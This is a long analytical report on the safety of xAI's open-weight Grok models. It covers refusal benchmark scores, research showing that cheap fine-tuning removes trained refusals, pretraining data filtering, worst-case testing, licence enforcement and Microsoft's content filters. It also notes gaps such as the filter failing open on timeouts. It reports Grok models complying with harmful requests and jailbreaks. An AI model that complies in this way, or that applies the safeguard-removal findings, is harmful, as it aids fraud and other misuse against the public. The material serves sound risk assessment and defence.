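The weights come without a safety report. The April 2026 version of the European Open Source AI Index, a university-backed audit of how open AI models are, found that the model card "provides only usage information". It found no research paper and no datasheet (a document describing a model's training data). A company that wanted to deploy Grok 2.5 would have to find out for itself which requests the model refuses.

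The index also notes that xAI hasn't published the base model from which it made Grok 2.5. With both versions, researchers could give each the same harmful requests and measure how many refusals post-training had added. Grok-1 is a base model and Grok 2.5 is post-trained, but they belong to different generations, so comparing them would mix the effect of post-training with a year of other changes.

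xAI's own instructions do contain one small demonstration that trained behaviour travels with weights. To check the installation, the user asks the model for its name, with no system prompt, and it should answer "Grok". Post-training is the likely source of that answer, and it still works on a stranger's computer. Whatever refusals xAI trained into the model would be there in the same way. How many there are is another matter.

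### How often Grok 2.5 refuses

There are few published measurements of Grok 2's refusals, and the figures usually quoted for Grok are for other models. xAI has said that the generations before Grok 4 would help with serious crimes, but it was describing several models together and gave no figure.

Results for Grok 4 are much easier to find. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected some from Stanford University's public benchmarks in November 2025. In its *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), Grok 4 scored 0.40 out of 1, the lowest of eight models, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.93. Grok 4 also came last among the six models with results in the institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), though its score was much higher, at 0.84.

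These scores don't show that an older Grok would do at least as badly, because Grok 4 is a reasoning model with different training, and xAI changed its approach to safety between the two. Even for Grok 4, the result depends heavily on the questions. Within the second benchmark, it scored 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.40 on HarmBench, both collections of harmful requests.

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) shows how much two Grok models can differ on the same test. The report tested Grok 3 mini, a small model from early 2025, and Grok 4 on 20 harmful requests in each of six categories, and then on a set of jailbreaks. The scores measure success in getting harmful content, so lower is safer.

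| | Grok 3 mini | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 75% | 0% |
| Misinformation | 25% | 25% |
| Average of all six categories | 50% | 18.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 76% | 5.2% |

Grok 4's scores are not a reliable guide to Grok 3 mini's. The two models' jailbreak scores differ by a factor of almost fifteen, although their misinformation scores are identical. Each category has only 20 requests, so one answer changes a score by five points and the smaller differences mean little, but the differences for cybercrime and jailbreaks are far too large to be chance. These results don't show how Grok 2.5 would score. It is older than both models, and the trend from Grok 3 mini to Grok 4 may not hold for earlier models.

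The 5.2% figure also seems inconsistent with outside tests of Grok 4 at its launch, in which most jailbreaks worked. The testers used different attacks, and xAI's service may have changed between the tests. It is hard to tell which of these explains the difference, because testers of a hosted model can't see what the company places before their message.

Because Grok 2.5's weights are open, a researcher with eight suitable processors could test the model with and without a safety prompt and know exactly what input it received. xAI hasn't published this comparison for Grok 4.

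Using the wrong chat template could spoil such a test, because the model may then behave more like a base model and fail to refuse for reasons unrelated to how well xAI trained it to refuse. The tester would also have to say whether the weights were the full two-byte version or a compressed one, since compression alters them slightly and could change some answers.

### What people have done with the files

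Grok-1 drew a lot of interest on GitHub, where its repository had 50,500 stars (bookmarks) and 8,400 forks (copies in users' own accounts) by October 2025. Probably only a small fraction of these users ever ran the model, since they could star or fork the code without downloading the 318-gigabyte model.

Developers outside xAI have made both models easier to run. xAI wrote Grok-1's code for JAX, a programming toolkit that many developers don't use, so others converted the model for more common software. Hugging Face hosts one such conversion. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users at once, includes code for both Grok-1 and Grok 2.5. This work makes the weights run faster and on more kinds of machine, but it doesn't address safeguards, which are left to the user.

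In August 2026, a year after Grok 2.5's release, its download page showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month. Such counts can include automated and repeated requests, so probably fewer people downloaded it. The page also listed ten compressed versions, seven fine-tuned versions and one merge, a model made by combining the weights of several others. It lists only versions that people shared on the site and linked to the original, so it leaves out private copies.

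Compressed versions do the most to widen the range of people who can run the model. Compression, or quantization, stores each parameter with fewer bits. Grok 2.5 needs about 540 GB at 16 bits per parameter, half that at 8 bits, and about 135 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit size fits into the memory of some expensive desktop computers. One compressed version comes from Unsloth, a company that specialises in making models cheaper to run. Its page repeats xAI's instructions on the chat template and links to xAI's licence, so a user who starts from this copy at least learns that there are terms.

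A fine-tuned version differs more from the original, since its maker may have changed what the model refuses. Seven fine-tuned versions is a small number for a model from a well-known company. Fine-tuning 270 billion parameters is expensive, and by 2026 developers could start from better open-weight models, many of them much smaller.

Commercial hosting of Grok 2.5 hardly developed. In August 2026, none of the outside companies that can offer models through Hugging Face's model pages offered it, although a counter beside the button for requesting it stood at 92. The licence may have put some of them off, since it makes commercial use subject to xAI's conditions. Dell listed the model as ready to run on one of its servers with Nvidia's H100 processors, for customers with their own machines, but by July 2026 Dell had marked it as deprecated and warned that it might remove it. A company could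 still host Grok 2.5 on its own site, but as far as the public record shows, most people who use the model run it themselves.

### The promised release of Grok 3

When Musk announced the release of Grok 2.5, he said Grok 3 would follow in roughly six months (Dey, 2025, *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, Reuters), which meant about February 2026. On 8 February 2026, an X user asked him whether xAI would open Grok 3, and he answered "Yes".

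TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) says that this confirmation "fulfills a pledge", but the confirmation only repeated the pledge, since no weights came with it. The weights were still missing that summer, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. That is a weak source, but nothing contradicts it, and no weights for Grok 3 or any later Grok model had come to light by early December 2026, when the promised release was about nine months overdue.

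Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 therefore remain the only Grok models that people can legitimately download and run. Both are far less capable than the models xAI sells, which limits their usefulness and the harm they can do. Grok 3 would be considerably more capable if xAI releases it. Musk described it in 2025 as ten times as capable as its predecessor, though that figure is hard to check.

xAI has released other things as open source in the meantime, and headlines about them can give the impression that a newer Grok is available. In January 2026 it published the algorithm that chooses posts for users' feeds on X. The algorithm makes use of Grok technology, but publishing it did not release the weights of the Grok chatbot.

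The release of Grok Build in July 2026 is easier to misread. Grok Build was then a command-line coding tool that ran on programmers' own computers. On 14 July it became known that running it in a folder could upload everything in that folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user said the upload had included his password database and private documents. xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete the data. A few hours later the company published the tool's entire code under the Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*).

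This code runs on the programmer's machine, where it reads files and passes work to a model. Anyone can now inspect what it sends and where, which was the issue in July. But the release doesn't include the model, so a programmer who uses the tool with Grok still depends on xAI's servers and whatever safeguards xAI has there.

The name has since become even less informative, because SpaceX now also uses Grok Build for the former Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. On 3 December 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that a deal keeps OpenAI's models available in it. A programmer can therefore use Grok Build without using a Grok model.

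## Whether trained refusals last once anyone can change the weights

Any refusals xAI trained into Grok 2.5 come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove those refusals with further training. No known test, by xAI or anyone else, measures how well Grok 2.5's refusals withstand this, so the evidence comes from other open-weight models.

### Why further training can undo a refusal

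A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. Post-training uses far less text and mainly changes how the model responds. A model trained to refuse requests for forged bank letters keeps the ability to write them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the view that safety training often adds a suppressive "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

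Removing a model's trained refusals takes much less work than teaching it a new ability. Teaching virology to a model that knew none would require a large amount of specialist text. If the model already knows virology, someone only has to change its tendency to refuse to discuss it.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. Training on harmless documents changes many of the weights that refusals depend on, and nothing in those documents trains the model to keep refusing. A company that fine-tuned Grok 2.5 on its own customer letters could make it refuse less, and might not notice unless it tested for that.

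### How little training it takes

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training by training it on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that harmless data could weaken refusals. The same year, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

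The twenty-cent attack used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, on a model whose weights were never public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* correctly concludes that restricting downloads leaves the underlying weakness in place. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's training data, refuse the job or withdraw the altered model. xAI has none of these options once a copy of Grok 2.5 is on someone else's machine.

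Since then, researchers have proposed dozens of training methods meant to make safeguards harder to remove. They usually test a safeguard by counting how many fine-tuning steps it survives, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. Inventors of these methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues found in their review that when other researchers attack the safeguards, the best last only several hundred steps and ordinary ones fail within dozens. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

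One reason for the gap is that inventors of defences tend to choose the attacks they test against. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences. It tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most harmful result. It scored answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, one of the jailbreak benchmarks that SpaceXAI uses. Scores here run from 0 to 1 and are high when an answer complies and is specific and convincing.

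They also required the altered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a damaged model can comply with every request and still be of little use to a criminal. Without this requirement, the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on that test.

Even with that limit, at least one attack pushed every model's score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Training on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less. One Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training.

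None of the defences withstood the full-strength attacks. The one that reduced the worst score most lowered it by only 0.12, and it also cut the model's general test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Some defences did much better against a weaker attack that used less training and few harmful examples, so they may help against accidental damage.

Most of these models are far smaller than Grok 2.5, which has 270 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues also ran fewer tests on two larger models and found that the larger size gave no protection.

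| Model | Parameters | Harmfulness after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8 billion | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 70 billion | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.86 |

Extending this to Grok 2.5 is a guess, since it is four times the size of the largest model tested and has a mixture-of-experts design. But there is no obvious reason it would be an exception, and xAI hasn't said that it trained the model to resist tampering. Base models ended up about as harmful as chat models after malicious training, so the fact that Grok-1, a base model, follows instructions poorly protects only against people who use it without further training.

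Most people who download a model will never try to remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, after which anybody can download the unsafe version. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It is unclear whether any of the few public fine-tunes of Grok 2.5 is among them.

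### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

If safety training only hides knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it by removing dangerous text before pre-training. This is the most durable safeguard researchers have found so far for open weights, though it works only for some kinds of danger.

The main evidence comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of technical terms, which were about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strictest version removed every flagged document, including many harmless ones. In the last phase of training, a milder version removed only the flagged documents that a small language model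 judged to be about the dangerous topics. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training itself.

The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology than the unfiltered one and did about as well on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models protected only by the best post-training methods. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the post-training safeguards in the other models.

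Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle by itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the real bottleneck would be the training text. Their test material, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, came from a project that cost over $200,000. Truly dangerous text should be harder to assemble, though they haven't measured how much harder.

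A filtered model can still use information it never learned in training. When the researchers gave one a relevant scientific abstract, it answered questions about the abstract well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. An attacker who can already find the right paper may not gain much from the model, though a model that can explain the paper and plan around it is probably more help than the paper alone.

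The second failure matters more for most misuse of Grok. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training text, but to do little about general tendencies such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare facts to write the swindler's letter. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it among the open questions.

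Later results mostly support filtering, but the size of its advantage varies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with RMU, a leading method for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the knowledge as with RMU if the developer had removed individual dangerous tokens, but only 1.5 times as much if the developer had removed whole documents. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents, yet found a tenfold advantage. The two studies used different models and compared filtering with different methods, so the advantage probably depends a good deal on such details. The gap between filtering and unlearning widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for large models, although Grok 2.5 is 150 times the size of the largest one tested.

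OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models and roughly halved several biology datasets. The larger model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained on the full amount of biology data.

xAI has never said whether it filtered the training data of Grok-1 or Grok 2.5, and nobody can add this safeguard to them now.

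### Testing the worst version before release

Developers usually test whether the model they are about to release refuses harmful requests. For open weights, this test doesn't cover the version a determined attacker would make. A developer can make that version first, in private, and measure what it can do.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could do by retraining the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

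The extra training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. A test that measured only refusals would not have revealed this ability. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training achieved little. The original model had never refused those tasks, and poor planning and clumsy use of tools held it back. Neither version could get through a simulated computer network without hints.

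OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions these tests addressed. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched its score.

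OpenAI was judging its own product, but it compared its retrained model with rivals that it hadn't retrained. That should have made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, biasing the comparison against release. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why the retrained model might not represent the worst case, including small training sets and simple tools.

The practice hasn't become standard. When Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, only gpt-oss had such a test, and they knew of no other frontier open-weight model with one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still calls it uncommon. Some developers have become more cautious in other ways. The Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights, according to Tse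 and colleagues, some of whom work there. They don't mention whether those partners tested a retrained version.

xAI published no worst-case test with either Grok release. For Grok-1 this was normal in March 2024. For Grok 2.5 it is harder to excuse. The release came "on the heels of" gpt-oss, as Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, put it, so OpenAI's method was already public. xAI also had suitable tests of its own. In the same month it reported how much Grok 4 knew about practical virology with the safeguards off. It could have put the same questions to Grok 2.5, both as released and after training it not to refuse.

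### How much risk the Grok releases added

The lack of a test matters less if the answer was already clear. On this view, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm that people can do with a model beyond what they could already do without it, so a weak model adds no risk if criminals already have something better.

Both Grok releases look fairly harmless by this measure. Grok 2.5 dated from the previous year, and Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* noted that by the time xAI published its weights, the leading open models were Chinese ones such as Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. Grok 2.5 needs eight large graphics processors to run, and retraining it would take more. The swindler would do better with a smaller, newer model that runs on an ordinary computer. Open models have since advanced much further. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot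 AI published the weights of Kimi K3. It has ten times as many parameters as Grok 2.5, and Forkast reports that it helped evaluators develop software exploits "without pushback".

The cost of retraining is the weakest reason to expect trained refusals to last. A fraud ring could rent the hardware, and only the first group to retrain the model has to pay for it, since everyone else can download the altered copy. If undoing the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $200 in 2023, a small criminal business could afford even ten times that for Grok 2.5.

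The argument that the released Grok models were weak is much better. More capable open models existed, and people could strip their safeguards just as easily, so neither Grok release probably gave criminals much that they lacked. This judgement rests on general rankings, because xAI published no comparison of what Grok 2.5 and its open rivals could do in dangerous subjects.

But the argument is a defense of these two releases, not of publishing unchecked weights in general. Tse and colleagues accept that a model well below the frontier needs only lighter measures, such as a simplified evaluation. Their framework is unlikely to be too strict, since it comes partly from a company that publishes weights. xAI's page for Grok 2.5 covers only how to run the model, so it doesn't meet even this lighter standard.

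Marginal risk is also a poor guide to a series of releases. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the newest model is 63% more useful to an attacker than the best one available at the start. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

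The excuse also weakens for newer models. xAI tends to open a model once its successors are established, as TechBriefly observes, so the risk depends on how long it waits and how fast other open models improve. Musk has promised to open Grok 3, which dates from February 2025. If xAI released it now, it would probably trail the best open models by a wide margin, and much of the excuse would still apply. Opening Grok 4 would be more serious because it outscored human experts on practical virology, and without xAI's filter, only trained refusals would keep that knowledge from anyone who downloaded the weights.

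## Licence terms and acceptable-use policies as safeguards

Anyone who downloads Grok receives a licence that sets out what they may do with the weights. The licence binds them legally but does not change how the model behaves.

A developer can also train a model to refuse what its terms forbid. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), an overview from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that many developers give this as a purpose of their reinforcement learning. For instance, the risks that Meta tried to reduce when training Llama 2 closely match the policy in that model's licence. xAI mentions no such training on its page for Grok 2.5.

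### Grok-1 has no rules against misuse

The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use Grok-1 commercially, modify it and pass it on, without any warranty from xAI, according to VentureBeat's *Musk's Grok AI goes open source*. Its conditions cover matters such as keeping copyright notices, and none of them forbids harmful use. The licence is also irrevocable, according to Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025), so xAI can't add rules for people who already have the model. Someone who used Grok-1 to write a fraudulent letter would still be guilty of fraud, but wouldn't have broken the licence.

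xAI could not have banned misuse and kept the licence open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition, and its executive director at the time, Stefano Maffulli, said in *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell* (2025) that a licence fails it if it limits the field of use. Musk called Grok 2.5 open source, but its licence has such limits.

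### What the Grok 2.5 licence requires

Anyone who downloads or uses the Grok 2.5 files accepts the licence. In the version of 4 November 2025, xAI (2025) allows anyone to use, copy, modify and share the model for research and non-commercial purposes. Businesses may use it commercially only if they and their affiliates follow all the "guardrails" in xAI's Acceptable Use Policy. The permission is revocable, so xAI can presumably withdraw it even from someone who has followed the rules.

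The condition on businesses adds only responsibility for their affiliates, because a later clause in the Grok 2.5 licence requires every user to follow the same acceptable-use policy and forbids illegal, harmful or abusive use. A business could lose the right to use the model because a sister company broke the policy.

The licence clause closest to a technical safeguard makes users responsible for suitable "filters and human oversight". Unlike xAI's rules for its own service, the licence doesn't limit how often a model may answer restricted questions. It also doesn't name the dangers a filter should cover or require any test, so a company could install a weak filter and argue that it suited the product.

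A breach ends the licence immediately, with no warning or time to fix it. The user must then stop using the model and delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions. The licence gives xAI no right to inspect anyone's machines, so unless a court intervened, xAI would have to take the user's word that the copies had been deleted.

xAI provides the model without warranty and caps its own liability at $100. A company whose product gave a customer dangerous advice could therefore expect almost nothing from xAI. The pensioner in the earlier example never agreed to the licence, so the cap shouldn't bind her. But the licence doesn't help her either, because it creates no rights for third parties.

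Only some of the clauses protect the public.

| What the licence provides | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Users must obey the law and the Acceptable Use Policy | The public |
| Users must have suitable safety measures | The public |
| After a breach, users must delete all copies | The public and xAI |
| Users may not train other general-purpose AI models with Grok or its outputs | xAI |
| Products must display "Powered by xAI" | xAI |
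| The licence ends if a user sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright | xAI |
| xAI gives no warranty and owes at most $100 | xAI |

The licence lets users fine-tune Grok but bars them from using the model or its outputs to create or improve any other large language model. This ban is presumably meant to keep rivals from copying Grok cheaply, but it would also prohibit a charity from using Grok 2.5's harmful answers to train another model to refuse harmful requests.

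This training ban conflicts with another clause, under which the agreement places no restrictions on "any use, modification, or sharing of any outputs". A court might treat the ban as a specific exception to that general rule, or it might let users rely on the rule's plain wording.

The contradiction also affects misuse. If the swindler asks Grok 2.5 for a letter to cheat the pensioner, he is using the model for a crime, which the licence clearly forbids. If he generates a sample letter out of curiosity and decides a week later to send it, he is using only an output. The licence's own wording does not restrict that, but the Acceptable Use Policy, which the licence also requires him to follow, forbids it.

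### What changed between August and November 2025

The first version of the licence, dated 23 August 2025, was titled Grok 2 Community License Agreement. Ollama's *Grok 2 (Quantized GGUF)* page, which offers a compressed copy of the model for download, still carries that version.

The condition on commercial use already applied in August. *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced*, published three days after the release, reported that businesses had to comply with every provision of xAI's policy, and The Decoder gave a similar account. The November version therefore did not change whether businesses could use the model.

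The clearest change was to the licence's scope. The licence became the xAI Community License Agreement, and the exception to its training ban, which had covered fine-tuning of "Grok 2", now covers "xAI Materials", meaning anything xAI chooses to put under the licence. The likely reason is Grokipedia, the company's online encyclopaedia, whose content SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers put under the same licence. (These terms name the company as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, or SpaceXSI, while xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses still named X.AI LLC in May 2026.) xAI could also use the text for Grok 3 with little rewriting.

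Nothing in the November version replaces the agreement that earlier downloaders accepted, so the August terms presumably still apply to them.

### A policy written for a service

The licence doesn't reproduce the Acceptable Use Policy but links to it, and the policy has grown a great deal. In the version of 2 January 2025, xAI (2025) set out three rules, which the licence repeats:

- Comply with the law. Examples of what this forbids include fraud, phishing, hacking and the sexual exploitation of children.
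- Do not harm people or property, for instance by developing biological or chemical weapons.
- Respect guardrails and don't mislead.

The current policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) took effect on 14 August 2026. It keeps the three headings but adds many more examples. Some protect people by forbidding sexual images of real persons, deceptive impersonation, forged documents and important decisions by the model about a person's job, credit or housing. The swindler's letter would now break several of these rules.

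Other additions protect the company. Users may not resell outputs, or use the service or its outputs to develop products that compete with SpaceXSI "whether directly or indirectly". This ban appears under the heading "Comply with the law", although competing with a company is normally legal.

The placement could matter to a business that runs Grok 2.5, because its right to use the model depends on following the policy. A public chatbot built on Grok 2.5 arguably competes with Grok, so on a literal reading the policy prohibits much of the commercial use that the licence allows. The policy also forbids copying or modifying xAI's models, which the licence expressly permits. A court would probably not let the policy override these permissions, since xAI wrote it for users of its service, which someone with a downloaded copy doesn't need. Still, a cautious company might choose a model with simpler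 terms.

It is also uncertain which version of the policy applies. xAI's contract with business customers requires them to follow the policy "as it may be updated from time to time". The Grok 2.5 licence doesn't include that wording, so a company that downloaded the model in 2025 could argue that it accepted only the shorter policy.

The policy's rule on guardrails creates a problem for safety research. It forbids users to get round safeguards unless they belong to an official red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or have xAI's written consent. In January 2025, xAI's "official blessing" was enough. The newer policy also explicitly bans jailbreaking. Researchers might therefore need permission to measure how often jailbreaks work on Grok 2.5, or to train away its refusals to find the worst case, even though the licence allows research and modification. The rule would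 not stop criminals from doing the same things without permission.

### Enforcing the licence against someone at home

xAI can enforce its licence against a swindler only if it learns what he has done. Unsloth offers a compressed version of Grok 2.5 that runs on a single Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory and produces at least five tokens a second. A 400-token scam letter would therefore take at most 80 seconds, and nothing he types has to leave the computer. xAI would probably hear of the letter only if the police seized his machine or he told somebody.

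xAI would then need his name. Hugging Face lets publishers require contact details before a download, and one re-upload of the Grok 2.5 weights does so. xAI's own page makes no such demand. A list of names would have been of limited use anyway, since people can give false details and the licence lets them pass copies on.

Finally, xAI would have to sue him in Tarrant County, Texas, because the licence sends all disputes to the courts there. If he lived abroad, xAI would then have to persuade a court in his country to enforce the judgment. By contrast, xAI once added a clause to its consumer terms that let it sue users in their own countries, according to Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*.

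Even if xAI sued the fraudster and won, it might achieve little. A court could order him to delete the model, but he could hide a copy or download another. xAI would also struggle to show much financial loss, because the stolen money was the pensioner's. It has a stronger financial reason to enforce the training ban, since a rival that copies Grok could take its customers. xAI is therefore more likely to sue over the clauses that protect its business than over those that protect the public.

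### Enforcing terms against an account holder

A company that hosts its own model can enforce its terms without going to court. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, dated 27 October, allow it to monitor use and to block individual requests or answers without notice. It can also suspend a customer, normally after allowing at least two business days to fix the problem, except in cases of illegal activity. Either side can end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

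The contract also requires customers to hold their own users to terms at least as protective as SpaceXSI's, share relevant logs when SpaceXSI investigates a suspected breach, and cut off an offender on reasonable request. A cloud company that runs Grok is in a similar position towards its customers. Microsoft, for example, sets its own duties for those who use Grok on Foundry and can close their accounts.

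These powers depend on what the host can see. SpaceXSI normally deletes requests and answers within 30 days but may keep them longer to investigate abuse. Customers can choose a "zero data retention" service, under which the company deletes everything within an hour and keeps no logs of the content, even for safety. The company could still block a request as it arrived, but it couldn't find out a week later who had asked for a forged bank letter.

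### Whom the terms can reach

The best argument for putting such terms on open weights is that they bind companies. A company has a name, assets and customers, so it has something to lose if it breaks a contract. Product makers that obey the licence have to display "Powered by xAI", so xAI can easily find them. A host can also serve thousands of people, and if it installs a good filter because of the licence, that filter checks all of their requests.

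A developer can use a licence to keep closer track of hosts than xAI does. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, a business that offers models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026, *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*). Moonshot's motive is probably money, but the same kind of term would let a developer identify its largest hosts and specify the filters they must run. It needn't put hosts off altogether, since seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter when Willison wrote about the release in July 2026.

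The objection is that the terms do nothing to stop anonymous or malicious users. Someone who commits fraud already risks prison, so the threat of losing a software licence is unlikely to deter them. If it did, they could switch to Grok-1, or to a better model that also has no rules on use.

The licence is close to useless against a determined criminal, but it may make a careless company more careful. For Grok 2.5, that benefit has probably been small, since hardly any companies appear to host the model.

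## How Microsoft's content filters work on a hosted Grok model

Microsoft filters both requests to Grok and Grok's answers with Azure AI Content Safety, a set of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that run beside the models on Foundry. The classifiers also check OpenAI's models. Microsoft now sells the service as part of Foundry Safety.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a housing association uses Grok on Foundry to answer tenants' questions. When a tenant sends a message, the filter rates its severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Another classifier checks whether the message looks like a jailbreak. If a rating reaches the limit in the association's settings, Grok never receives the message, and the association's software gets an error.

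If the message passes, Grok writes an answer, and the filter rates it in the same four categories and checks it for copies of published text, such as song lyrics, or of public computer code. When the filter blocks an answer, the software normally receives only a code giving the reason, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. With long answers, part of the text occasionally gets through. The association decides what the tenant then sees.

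Grok reads the whole conversation, but the filter checks only the user's latest message for the four harms, according to Microsoft. Each check adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds.

If the filter fails or takes too long, the service sends Grok's answer unchecked, with an error note in the accompanying data. If the association's programmers didn't make their software check for that note, the tenant sees the unfiltered answer.

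### Categories, severity levels and defaults

The filter has four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. By default it blocks medium and high, in both requests and answers. Microsoft defines the levels separately for each category, and for hate they look like this:

| Severity | What it covers in the hate category | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | News, history or statistics about discrimination | Passes |
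| Low | Stereotypes and prejudiced opinions | Passes |
| Medium | Descriptions of a group as inferior, or denial of the Holocaust | Blocked |
| High | Calls for violence against a group, or praise of genocide | Blocked |

In the violence category, Microsoft's filters rate instructions for attacking a person as medium severity and plans for a terrorist attack as high. They rate advice on how to injure oneself as medium and suicide methods as high. They rate any sexual content involving children as high.

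Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. They work in many other languages, but Microsoft warns that their accuracy may vary. In Polish or Arabic, for example, they may miss more harmful content or flag more harmless content.

Jailbreak detection gives a yes or no for each request, not a severity level, and is on by default. A related check detects hostile instructions hidden in documents that the model reads, such as an email it is asked to summarise. This check is off by default, as Microsoft's *Configure content filters* shows.

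Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6 accept images on Foundry, and Microsoft's classifiers can rate images, but Microsoft doesn't document whether the default filter checks images sent to Grok. The defaults vary by model developer. Microsoft lists image settings for some OpenAI models and states that the filter checks only text for two of Meta's Llama models. An operator that lets users send images to Grok would therefore have to test whether the filter checks them.

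### Answers that appear as the model writes them

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text while the model is still writing it. The filter therefore can't check the whole answer before the reader sees any of it. By default, Microsoft holds back each chunk until the filter has checked it, so the text arrives in blocks. If the fourth chunk is hateful, the filter ends the answer there, but the reader has already seen the first three.

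Operators who find this too slow can choose asynchronous filtering, which shows the user each word immediately and checks it slightly later. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters (about 170 English words) of the offending text. The user could see a whole paragraph of abuse before the warning arrives, and the operator's software then has to remove it from the screen. Microsoft (2023) first offered the option only to approved customers because some harmful text could get through. Any customer can choose it now, although Microsoft lists it for OpenAI's GPT models and doesn't mention Grok.

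### What a customer can loosen or switch off

Customers can change a good deal without asking Microsoft.

| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Block from low severity upwards, or only at high severity | Any customer |
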